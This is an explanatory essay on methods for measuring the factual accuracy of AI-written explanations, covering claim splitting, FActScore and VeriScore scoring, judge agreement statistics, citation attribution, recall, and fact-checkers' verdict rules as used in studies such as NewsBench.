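# Measuring the factual accuracy of AI-written explanations against human fact-checkers

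## What is measured, and the three parts people play in it

Researchers measure the factual accuracy of an AI-written explanation by splitting the text into claims, having a judge (a person or another model) check each claim against evidence, and counting how many claims the evidence supports. An explanation here is a text of one or more sentences that tells a reader why something is so or what is known about it. A claim is one statement from that text that a person can check on its own. Researchers often then compare the score with how well people do. Those people may be fact-checkers, who have trained to verify claims or do it for a living, or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

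Measuring accuracy matters because many readers now get explanations from models and don't check them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey in which 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Of those who used it to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) found that only a third of people who see AI answers in search results say they consistently click through to the sources. Human verdicts are also used to train models, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training depends on people judging outputs accurately. Where people can't, training may reward text that only looks good.

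Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about rumours its reporters were checking. One question was whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles III had intervened in London's affairs and had expressed concerns about Khan's policies. The links it gave as evidence led to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

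This answer contains three claims: that no reports have William challenging Khan, that the King has intervened in London's affairs, and that the King has expressed concerns about Khan's policies. A judge who knows the facts marks one accurate and two false. Factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, is one third, and the false-claim rate is two thirds. If the judge treats the sentence about the King as a single claim, both figures become one half, so the rule for splitting an answer into claims can change the score by itself. Neither number measures what the answer left out. For that, someone has to list the facts an explanation should contain and calculate the share it does contain, which is called factual recall.

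The example shows how a score is produced but reveals little about how often Gemini makes mistakes. The 39 major errors that Full Fact counted across several chatbots in five months are not an error rate, and Full Fact asked only about claims that were already causing trouble online. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them.

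### Author, judge, source of the reference label

Suppose somebody now reports that the model is "below human performance". What that means depends on what the people in the study did.

Fact-checkers may serve as authors. A fact-checker answers the same question about Prince William as the model, and judges check both texts, ideally without knowing which is which. The model is below human performance if a smaller share of its claims are found accurate, or if it omits more of what a reader needs. Both texts can contain errors, so the human author can score worse than the model. The result also depends heavily on who the human author was, how long they had and what they could look up.

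Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* uses human answers as the standard for scoring chatbots, so it isn't such a contest, although it resembles one. Over ten weeks, the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day, and its staff scored the repeated answers to 22 of those questions against their own benchmark answers. Nobody scored the benchmark answers, so they couldn't fall short, and a chatbot could at best match them.

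In other studies people are judges. They read text they didn't write and decide whether it is accurate, and a model does the same job. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave 475 crowd workers a total of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. In a typical item, taken from an answer about why some lakes are green, the worker decides whether phosphorus and nitrogen really act as fertilizers for algae. The crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time on average, and a model with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. In a study like this, "below human performance" would mean that the model checks sentences less accurately than people do, not that it writes less accurately. "Human" here refers to a crowd that the researchers had screened for general competence, but not for skill at verifying facts.

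People also usually supply the reference label, which is the verdict a study treats as correct. In the study by Jain and colleagues, three raters trained in fact verification labelled each sentence, and the majority decided. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test that rests entirely on such labels. Fifteen models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. PolitiFact scores 100% on this test because its own ratings are the reference labels. A model that is "below human performance" has therefore disagreed with PolitiFact some of the time, and each disagreement counts as the model's error, even if PolitiFact was wrong. Human verdicts can also set the standard for automated judges. In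 *Introducing NewsBench*, forumai describes adjusting its AI judges until they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time.

Errors in the reference labels limit every score. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a system that always answers correctly scores 97% on a true-or-false test.

The same people can also play more than one part. In the Prince William case, Full Fact's staff judged the chatbot's answer using their own research as the reference. That is sensible in one way, since nobody else had looked at the rumour so closely, but it leaves no independent check on the judges.

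### True, supported, believed

A judge also has to know which property of a claim to assess: accuracy (whether it is true), attribution (whether the cited source supports it), or persuasiveness (whether readers believe it). Studies that report a single "error rate" often mix at least the first two.

The claims about the King are inaccurate, but Full Fact's description suggests that the links support them, so a judge who only compares the text with its sources would pass them. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes an answer that was both inaccurate and poorly supported. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages cited, one had no date, one was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years.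 In another case, the overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

True answers often have incomplete support. Oumi, an AI company, tested AI Overviews for The New York Times on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support in the cited text for every claim.

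The 91% covers only the fact that each question asked for, not the statements around it, so it does not measure factual precision. Webb describes the third of all claims that lacked support as hallucinated, but many of them may well be true, and the test could not separate those from the false ones. AI judges gave the verdicts, and people checked small samples (25 overviews in the one example Webb gives). Google objected that SimpleQA's own answers, which served as the reference labels, contain errors.

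The denominator can also differ between accounts of the same result. The Star reported that 37% of correct answers lacked full support before Google's upgrade to Gemini 3, and 56% did after it. In Webb's breakdown, those percentages are shares of all the overviews, correct and incorrect, in a matched set of 158 queries. Among the correct overviews alone, the figures are about 42% and 60%.

Journalists who judged chatbots' answers about the news counted factual inaccuracy separately from other problems. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that staff at 22 public service media organisations assessed more than 3,000 responses. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses, sourcing problems in 31% and factual inaccuracy in only 20%. Quoting 45% as the share of answers with false claims would therefore overstate that share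 more than twofold.

Only readers can show how persuasive an explanation is; checking its claims can't. But the text does show that a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues had models write paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts. They scored the paragraphs separately for support in the literature, certainty of wording, and whether the cited publications exist (a looser test than attribution, since a real paper may not support the claim). Most correlations between the scores were close to zero, and certainty of wording did not correlate with any of the others. Testers of Google's AI search features similarly noticed that correct and incorrect answers came with similar confidence, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

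None of this measures belief directly, and Simon's 75% refers to trust in general, not belief in a particular false claim. Jain and colleagues came closer to measuring it. They found that crowd workers who saw a model's reasoning, verdict and confidence relied on them too much, while workers' trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and quoted evidence.

### How far two judges agree

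These scores all depend on judges' verdicts, so researchers usually have at least two judges label the same claims and report how well their verdicts match. The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of claims on which both judges give the same verdict. Raw agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because two judges who both believe the fake articles about the King would agree with each other and both be wrong.

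Raw agreement is also easy to inflate. If nearly all claims in a text are true, two judges who wave nearly everything through will agree nearly all the time, even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each judge used each label in the same proportion but assigned the labels at random. If there are two labels and the judges mark shares $a$ and $b$ of the claims as supported, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

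Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all the judges' labels and reassigned them at random. Alpha works with more than two judges, even if some of them skipped some claims. It can also weight disagreements by size, which suits an ordered scale like PolitiFact's, where two judges who choose neighbouring ratings disagree only slightly.

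Now take two judges and 100 claims. Each judge marks 95 claims as supported, and they agree on 90.

| | Judge B: supported | Judge B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: supported** | 90 | 5 |
| **Judge A: unsupported** | 5 | 0 |

Chance agreement is $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$, so agreement of 90% is slightly below chance, even though it sounds excellent. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about −0.05, and alpha is nearly the same.

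The table shows why both are right. The exercise is meant to find unsupported claims, and each judge flagged five, but they had none in common. All 90 agreements are on claims that neither judge flagged. If they had flagged the same five, raw agreement would have risen by only ten points, to 100%, while kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 1. If each judge had marked half the claims as supported, the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8, because chance agreement would have been only 0.5.

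Abu Ahmad and colleagues had two annotators in each of five fields decide whether claims from AI-written paragraphs had support. The pair in arts and humanities agreed on 73% of claims, with a kappa of 0.06. The pair in physical sciences and mathematics agreed on 61%, with a kappa of 0.28, so the two statistics rank these fields in opposite order. On the *Bhagavad Gita*, the annotators disagreed about one claim in 17 (94% raw agreement), but kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero when one annotator gives every claim the same label and the other does not, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement. For the philosopher Frantz Fanon, the annotators agreed on all 14 claims and the paper still lists kappa as 0.00, although the formula there gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

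How to read such low values is somewhat disputed. Abu Ahmad and colleagues report raw agreement alongside kappa because, they argue, kappa underestimates agreement when one label dominates. It does seem perverse to give two annotators a lower score because the text they checked was mostly accurate, and with only a handful of flagged claims, changing one verdict can shift kappa a lot. But a low kappa with lopsided labels is still a fair sign that the data contain hardly any evidence that the judges can recognise the same errors. In arts and humanities, the low values seem to reflect both lopsided labels and real disagreement. Lopsided labels explain the low value for the *Bhagavad Gita*, but on causal role theories of functional explanation, a topic in philosophy, the annotators agreed on only three of nine claims, which is poor agreement by any statistic.

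The practical remedy is to publish the four counts in the table. Readers can then calculate agreement separately for each label by doubling the number of claims to which both judges gave it and dividing by the total number of times the two judges used it. For the two judges above, this gives 180/190, or about 95%, for "supported" and 0/10 for "unsupported".

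## Breaking an explanation into claims that can be checked

Before two judges can agree or disagree about a claim, someone has to decide where it starts and ends. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, developed a procedure that later researchers have copied or tried to fix. They divided text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, because whole sentences were too coarse. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed facts that the source supported with facts that it didn't.

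Take a text $y$, its set of atomic facts $A_y$, and a source $C$ that the researchers choose in advance. The text's score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

where the indicator is 1 if $C$ supports the fact and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. This is factual precision, with every text counting equally however long it is. If a text of 5 claims and a text of 45 claims each contain one error, the average of their scores is 89%, but pooling the 50 claims gives 96%.

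### How people did the scoring

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some very obscure, and asked three models for a biography of each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into facts, and human annotators revised the result. The annotators split InstructGPT's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so in their judgment the facts were more often too small than too large.

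Freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and had passed a two-hour test then labelled each fact against English Wikipedia. They marked a fact "supported" if Wikipedia backed it, "not supported" if Wikipedia contradicted it or didn't mention it, and "irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the prompt or depended on an earlier unsupported fact. For example, the annotators found no support for the statement that Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so they marked "*Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show" as irrelevant.

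Annotation cost about $4 per text. Two people labelled 10% of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI, which has a search engine. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, but the labels were not very lopsided. If both annotators used the three labels in the same proportions as in the whole data set, kappa, which does correct for chance, would be roughly 0.9 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for PerplexityAI.

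The models' scores of 42%, 58% and 71% are now only of historical interest, but the treatment of irrelevant facts still matters. Annotators were told to remove these facts without checking them, yet the published scores match a calculation that keeps them in the denominator and counts them as failures. Annotators found support in Wikipedia for about 85% of the PerplexityAI facts they checked, compared with its published score of 71%.

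Min and colleagues also looked at why annotators disagreed. Mistakes accounted for 21% of the disagreements. For example, one annotator missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which Wikipedia mentions only in a table on the England team's page. About 70% came from facts that were open to debate. It is debatable, for instance, whether Wikipedia supports the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor", because the title of his page includes "(inventor)" but Alexander Graham Bell had already invented the metal detector that made Fischer famous.

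A "not supported" label can also be a mistake, or it can mark a fact that is true but missing from Wikipedia. Of 30 PerplexityAI facts with this label, three had been mislabeled by annotators. In a separate sample of 30 unsupported ChatGPT facts about obscure people, three had support elsewhere on the web. With samples this small, the true share in either case could be from about 2% to 27%.

The choice of source has a larger effect when a machine does the checking. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with full internet access judge 786 facts from biographies. An automated FActScore that consulted a single Wikipedia page matched the majority verdict on only 70% of them. For instance, it found no support for a statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it checked the page of the actor Lanny Flaherty instead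 of the film's page. A two-stage method that also ran a Google search for unsupported facts matched the majority verdict on 89%.

### Three assumptions that explanations break

The FActScore formula rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come fairly close to meeting the assumptions. They warned against using the method on nuanced or debatable material, which seriously limits its use for scoring explanations.

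Causal claims are the clearest problem. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence stating that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A judge can easily check that Johnson was impeached, but the sentence is about the precedent, and splitting it further loses that point. Similarly, "this lake is green because phosphorus feeds its algae" can be split into "this lake is green" and "phosphorus feeds algae", and both may be true even if something else makes the lake green. Unless the list of claims also includes the causal link, the explanation can score 100% and still be wrong about why the lake is green.

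Hedges are also difficult to handle. If the splitter drops "probably" from "phosphorus probably caused the bloom", a judge may reject a carefully worded sentence. If "probably" stays, the judge has to decide how strong the evidence is, which isn't a yes-or-no question. Even in biographies, 16% of the disagreements Min and colleagues examined were about facts that Wikipedia implied but didn't state, and another 11% were about how strict to be.

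Sources also conflict. One Wikipedia page gives 2009 in its text and 2008 in a table as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. A rule about which source to trust is enough to settle a date, but when historians or scientists disagree about a cause, applying such a rule amounts to taking a side.

Checking facts separately can also miss an error in how they are combined. *FACTSCORE*'s procedure could pass a biography that merges two people with the same name, because each fact is true of one of them. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), annotators therefore first group the facts by the person they seem to describe, then check each group against one person's page.

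### Which claims to keep, and how large to make them

Song and colleagues responded by extracting only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. They exclude opinions, advice and fiction, as well as a comparison of the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. They give the extraction model each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name.

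Keeping the details together also prevents trivial claims from raising the score. Song and colleagues quote the output of an earlier automatic splitter, which turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If a judge accepts the first two claims but finds no support for the praise, the statement scores 2 out of 4 after splitting, compared with 0 out of 1 as a single claim.

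The claims left after this filtering are still hard to check. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 extracted claims with Google search results. The search supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided, often because nothing in the results confirmed the connection between the parts of a claim. The researchers then merged "contradicted" and "undecided" into "unsupported", so 45% of the claims fell into that category, most of them undecided.

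More recent studies label such cases separately. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) let annotators mark a claim "Unevaluable" if it was an opinion, or "Unclear" if it was garbled. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) let its annotators answer that they could not tell from the evidence, and showed them each claim next to its original sentence and the neighbouring ones. Filtering does not remove all ambiguity, however. After discarding unverifiable statements from existing test sets, *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) still flagged 344 of 1,749 items as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled, and people then had to examine them.

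Machines now do most of the splitting, and they rarely distort the text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 machine-made claims from 15 responses. One misstated the response, and 13 made no sense without their context. But a faithful claim can still be too large or too small, and there may be no single right size. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites experiments in which the best size depended on the system that checked the claims. Adding context can also make claims less faithful. In the comparison in *TriQua* (2026), VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand alone, but they followed from the original text less often than other methods' claims did.

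Together, these choices can change a score substantially. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rescored biographies from the FActScore study, using different models to split the text into claims and check them. GPT-4's biographies scored 50%, compared with 73% and 60% in the original study's two automated set-ups, but the ranking of ten models hardly changed. An absolute score therefore means little unless the procedure is known, and a fair comparison has to use the same procedure for the model's text and the human's, as Min and colleagues did with some human-written biographies.

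### Whether a citation carries its sentence

Splitting a text into claims also separates the claims from their citations, and having a citation is not evidence that a claim is accurate. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had a citation.

*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) tests citations without taking sentences out of context. The researchers had models write explanations of why 100 claims were true or false, with numbered citations to passages of evidence. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The researchers then picked one passage, such as a statement that Facebook makes no such donations, and hid every citation to it. Five crowd workers per claim read the passage and the whole explanation, and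 marked the sentences that should cite that passage.

If the explanation cited the passage in two sentences and a worker marks those two and one more, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.8. GPT-4 achieved the best average F1, 0.74, with evidence it had selected itself, and scored 0.63 with evidence selected by people. Scores varied widely between explanations, with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

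F1 can be low even when the citations are good, because two passages often make the same point, as several did about this scam. A worker may then reasonably match one passage to a sentence for which the model cited the other. The workers only matched sentences to passages, so an explanation can have a high F1 and still be false. The test is useful for explanations mainly because it can detect a real source attached to the wrong step of an argument.

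### From false claims to texts with a false claim

Readers meet whole explanations, so they may care less about the share of claims that are false than about the chance that a text contains a false claim at all. If each claim is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, a text with $n$ claims is entirely free of false ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one is therefore

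$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each claim independently has a probability $p$ = 4% of being false, the chance that an explanation contains at least one false claim is 18% for 5 claims, 46% for 15 and 71% for 30. Most 30-claim explanations can therefore contain a false claim even when 96% of all their claims are accurate.

Real errors cluster, which lowers the share of texts that contain a false claim. Suppose one text in five is about an obscure subject and 20% of its claims are false, while the other four contain no errors. The average false-claim rate is still 4%, but only about 20% of 30-claim texts contain a false claim, compared with 71% if errors were independent. The share is lower because a text with six false claims counts only once.

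Errors probably cluster partly because subjects differ. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Errors within a text seem to be more weakly linked. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and practically none between facts further apart. However, they measured errors against each text's own average, which removes differences between texts. They also put a false statement, such as a wrong date of birth, into the opening sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and let the model continue. Precision in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the change.

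OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model, reports both kinds of rate for prompts like those in real ChatGPT conversations, using a model as the judge. The figures in the first two columns below come from its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column applies the formula to the average number of claims per response.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
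|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 66% |

The gap between the last two columns reflects error severity as well as clustering, because the claim rate counts both minor and major errors while the response rate counts only major ones. The two effects cannot be separated using the published figures. The choice of unit also changes the size of the improvement. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower share of incorrect claims and a 78% lower share of responses with a major error.

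By September 2026, OpenAI had changed its measure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether a response contains any error, in test conversations where users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so they can't be compared with the 2025 figures.

### What precision leaves out

A text can have perfect precision if it leaves out whatever is difficult. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that mentions her exclusion from the succession but doesn't explain how she still became queen.

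Models can also abstain from answering, and FActScore leaves out those prompts. ChatGPT abstained on 14% of the biographies, and counting those as zero would have cut its score from 58% to 50%. Whether that would be fairer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, the question set from Oumi's test of AI Overviews. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%. They answered almost the same share correctly (22% and 24%), but gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of the questions and o4-mini on 75%.

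Precision can also fall as explanations get longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, precision was 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. They attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of its most reliable information, since precision dropped more when it kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. Precision alone is therefore a poor basis for comparing a model's 500-word explanation with a fact-checker's 100-word one.

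VeriScore includes a correction for short answers. If $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ the median number of claims that the tested models produce, recall is $\min(S/K, 1)$, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This penalises brevity but doesn't measure coverage, because any $K$ supported claims give full recall. Adding a model that produces many claims to the test can also raise $K$ and lower the other models' recall.

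In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instead built a list of facts that each answer should contain. They retrieved documents on the question, had a model extract the facts, and had a model judge check which ones the answer covered. The judge also rated each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it was to the topic, so that missing an important fact could lower the score more. On questions from LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made roughly eight claims for every fact on the list. It had the highest recall of six models (44%) and the lowest precision (29%).

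Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Their absolute figures also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o mini's biographies had a precision of only 13%, while Zhao and colleagues measured over 90% for GPT-4o on a biography task with the same number of people. GPT-4o mini is a weaker model, but most of the gap is probably because the judge had so little evidence. The lists for biographies averaged 11 facts, and the most common verdict was "not supported" rather than "contradicted".

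Precision and recall both treat a slip in a side remark like an error in the answer itself. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) illustrates this with answers about the planets. One gives their number as nine, and another gets the number right but swaps Earth and Venus in the order. The two receive equally high scores, though only one has the main fact wrong. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives each claim $j$ a weight $w_j$ and calculates

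$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum_j w_j t_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If an answer has one false central claim with a weight of 5 and nine true side claims with a weight of 1, its precision drops from 90% to 64%. A weight of 2 would give 82%, so somebody has to defend the 5. For explanations the case for weighting is strong all the same, because the claim that carries the "why" may be only one of thirty.

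## How fact-checkers reach and settle a verdict

After splitting an explanation into claims, researchers need a verdict on each one. Suppose a chatbot writes that, as of 11 May 2026, most states openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council as seriously lacking in legitimacy. Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations of AI systems, uses a claim like this as an example in NewsBench, its test of how chatbots handle the news. Two competent fact-checkers can reach opposite verdicts on such a claim without either getting a fact wrong. The verdict used in the score depends largely on rules set before the checking began.

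Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes how professional fact-checkers normally work. They first establish what the speaker meant, including any underlying assumption, because accurate facts can support a misleading point. Then they ask the speaker for a source, gather evidence and sometimes consult experts. They aim for at least two sources for the central claim, unless only one relevant source exists, and prefer data tables and legal documents to press releases. A second researcher reviews every article before it goes online.

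The resulting article guides readers through the evidence so they can make up their own minds. A scoring protocol has to label each claim instead, often for hundreds of claims, so it needs firm rules on points that an article can leave open. Asking the speaker is also less useful when the speaker is a chatbot, because someone then has to check its answer too.

### Rules to fix before the checking starts

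Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) recruited two tiers of experts for *NewsBench*. Tier 1 consists of senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders, who define standards and settle difficult cases. Tier 2 consists of specialists who apply the standards, such as a regional expert at a foreign policy institute. For factuality, Tier 2 specialists with fact-checking experience also led the work on the standard. That seems sensible, because establishing what 193 governments have said in public takes different skills from knowing diplomats well.

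The judges also need instructions and context. In NewsBench, an AI model first extracts and filters the claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, be specific enough to check, contain a single assertion, and match what the response said. The experts then see each claim with the user's question, the full response and its date, and rate the claim "true" or "false".

Judges may look for evidence in any external source, whereas the annotators in the FActScore study could use only Wikipedia. For the Security Council claim, that could include speeches, voting records and joint statements. Wider access makes judges less likely to miss good evidence, but they may also find someone else's verdict on the same claim. Chatbots with a search engine have the same problem, because they may find a published fact-check. In its August 2026 test of online rumours, Full Fact asked models about false claims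 before and after it had written about them, and several gave misinformation at both stages.

Judges also need a date against which to assess whether a claim is true. The Security Council claim includes one, but many claims don't. If a chatbot correctly states in March how much a benefit pays and the amount then changes, a judge who looks it up in August will find a different figure. NewsBench's experts therefore judge each claim by the information available when the chatbot wrote it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, used an AI judge that checked all claims on 1 August 2026 against the web as it stood that day. This is simpler, but more claims can go out of date as the gap between the conversation and the check grows.

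A claim can also be true or false before anyone can prove it. If a chatbot blames a plane crash on the pilot, and investigators establish a year later that engine failure caused it, the claim was false all along. Judges should use the later evidence to decide whether readers were misinformed, but not to decide whether the author was careless. Later evidence can also make a test of automated fact-checking too easy. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) listed evidence published after the claim among the flaws of earlier datasets when they introduced *AVERITEC*, a collection of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations.

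Judges may also be stricter with a text if they know a machine wrote it, so a comparison of human and AI explanations should hide who wrote each one. Showing judges only isolated claims helps by removing most of the style that might reveal the author, but it also removes context they may need. NewsBench's experts read only AI-written responses, so they couldn't favour human authors, but they could have favoured a particular company's model. NewsBench doesn't report whether they knew which model wrote each response.

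*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a doubtful belief of theirs with a chatbot. The researchers presented the chatbot to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and found no significant difference in how far people changed their minds. But judges looking for errors have a different task from readers open to persuasion, so the result is a weak reason to skip blinding.

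### Independent verdicts and a referee

Two judges now check the Security Council claim separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both find critical statements from 80 of the 193 member states and nothing either way from the other 113. One judge marks the claim true because all 80 states that took a position are critical. The other marks it false because 80 out of 193 is not "most". In NewsBench, a Tier 1 expert then decides between them, a step called adjudication.

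Adjudication, in which a referee settles disagreements between two judges, takes less work than a majority vote among three judges. If each judge errs on 10% of claims, independently of the others, two judges disagree on 18% of claims and are both wrong on 1%. A referee who also errs 10% of the time wrongly settles another 1.8% of claims, so 2.8% of the final labels are wrong. A three-judge vote has the same error rate but takes three verdicts per claim, while adjudication takes 2.18 on average. Neither method corrects a mistake that the first two judges share, and judges with similar training are probably both wrong on more than 1% of claims.

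Full Fact's reviewers, by contrast, read a colleague's finished draft. This may be a good way to catch errors, but the reviewer's opinion is not independent of the author's, so researchers can't use it to measure how well two fact-checkers agree.

In NewsBench, experts showed low agreement on whether claims were true. On about 300 test claims, Krippendorff's alpha for factuality was only 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.51. Experts agreed more when sorting cited sources into six types, such as "scholarly" or "journalistic" (0.83), and even when judging whether a response was politically neutral (0.72).

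False claims are much rarer than true ones in the full dataset, so Wilde and colleagues raised their share in the test set to 20%. Lopsided labels therefore don't explain the low alpha of 0.39. If 20–25% of the experts' verdicts were "false" and two experts judged each claim, that alpha means they agreed on a little under 80% of the claims. Calculated separately for each label, agreement would be almost 90% for "true" but only slightly above 50% for "false". This also means that a referee settled at least a fifth of the labels the researchers later used to score their AI judge.

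The experts had recorded their reasoning, so Wilde and colleagues could examine why they disagreed. Most disagreements came from how strictly the experts applied the standard, not from different views of the facts. Wilde and colleagues give the example of the Security Council claim, where experts can reasonably differ on how much evidence "most states" requires.

This is reassuring about the experts' knowledge but less so about the scores, because a strict pair of judges and a lenient pair can still report different false-claim rates for the same text. Clearer instructions may help. For source type, revised guidelines raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.82 on the claims used to develop them. But after a similar revision of the factuality guidelines, alpha was only 0.47 on the development claims and 0.39 on new ones. A rule for words like "most" and "all" would remove some disagreements, though it's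 hard to write one for every vague word in an explanation.

### When the evidence settles nothing

Protocols differ on how a judge should label a claim that the evidence neither proves nor disproves. NewsBench's experts mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. They mark all other claims true, including ambiguous ones and those on which experts legitimately disagree. With the invented numbers above, they would mark the Security Council claim true because nothing shows that the 113 silent states are content with the Council. The FActScore rule counts missing support against a claim, so the same evidence would make it "not supported".

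The default verdict for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts can matter more than the differences between models. In the VeriScore study, 45% of the claims failed for lack of support, but only 3% would have failed if only contradicted claims had counted as failures. People who could research further would have left fewer claims undecided, but the gap between the two failure rates would probably still be large.

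Wilde and colleagues also use the word "unsupported" for the claims that their experts marked false, even though lack of support was not enough for that verdict. Their share of "unsupported" claims therefore measures something different from VeriScore's.

There are good arguments for both defaults. Plenty of true statements are hard to find online, and it seems unfair to count a claim as an error because a judge gave up searching. The FActScore approach also makes the score depend on how well the chosen source covers the subject. But there is rarely evidence against invented details. If a chatbot makes up a remark by a minister at a private meeting, there will usually be no record that the minister didn't say it. The claim that King Charles had expressed concerns about Sadiq Khan's policies is similar. Under NewsBench's rule, a judge who found no denial and didn't recognise the cited articles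 as fake would have to pass it.

Full Fact's practice with public figures is closer to requiring support. When politicians or journalists make claims without evidence, Full Fact puts the burden of proof on them and demands that they publish evidence. This is an editorial policy rather than a scoring rule, but a similar burden seems appropriate for chatbots, which can very easily produce unverifiable detail. It is harder to apply fairly to human authors, who may know something from a phone call that no judge can look up.

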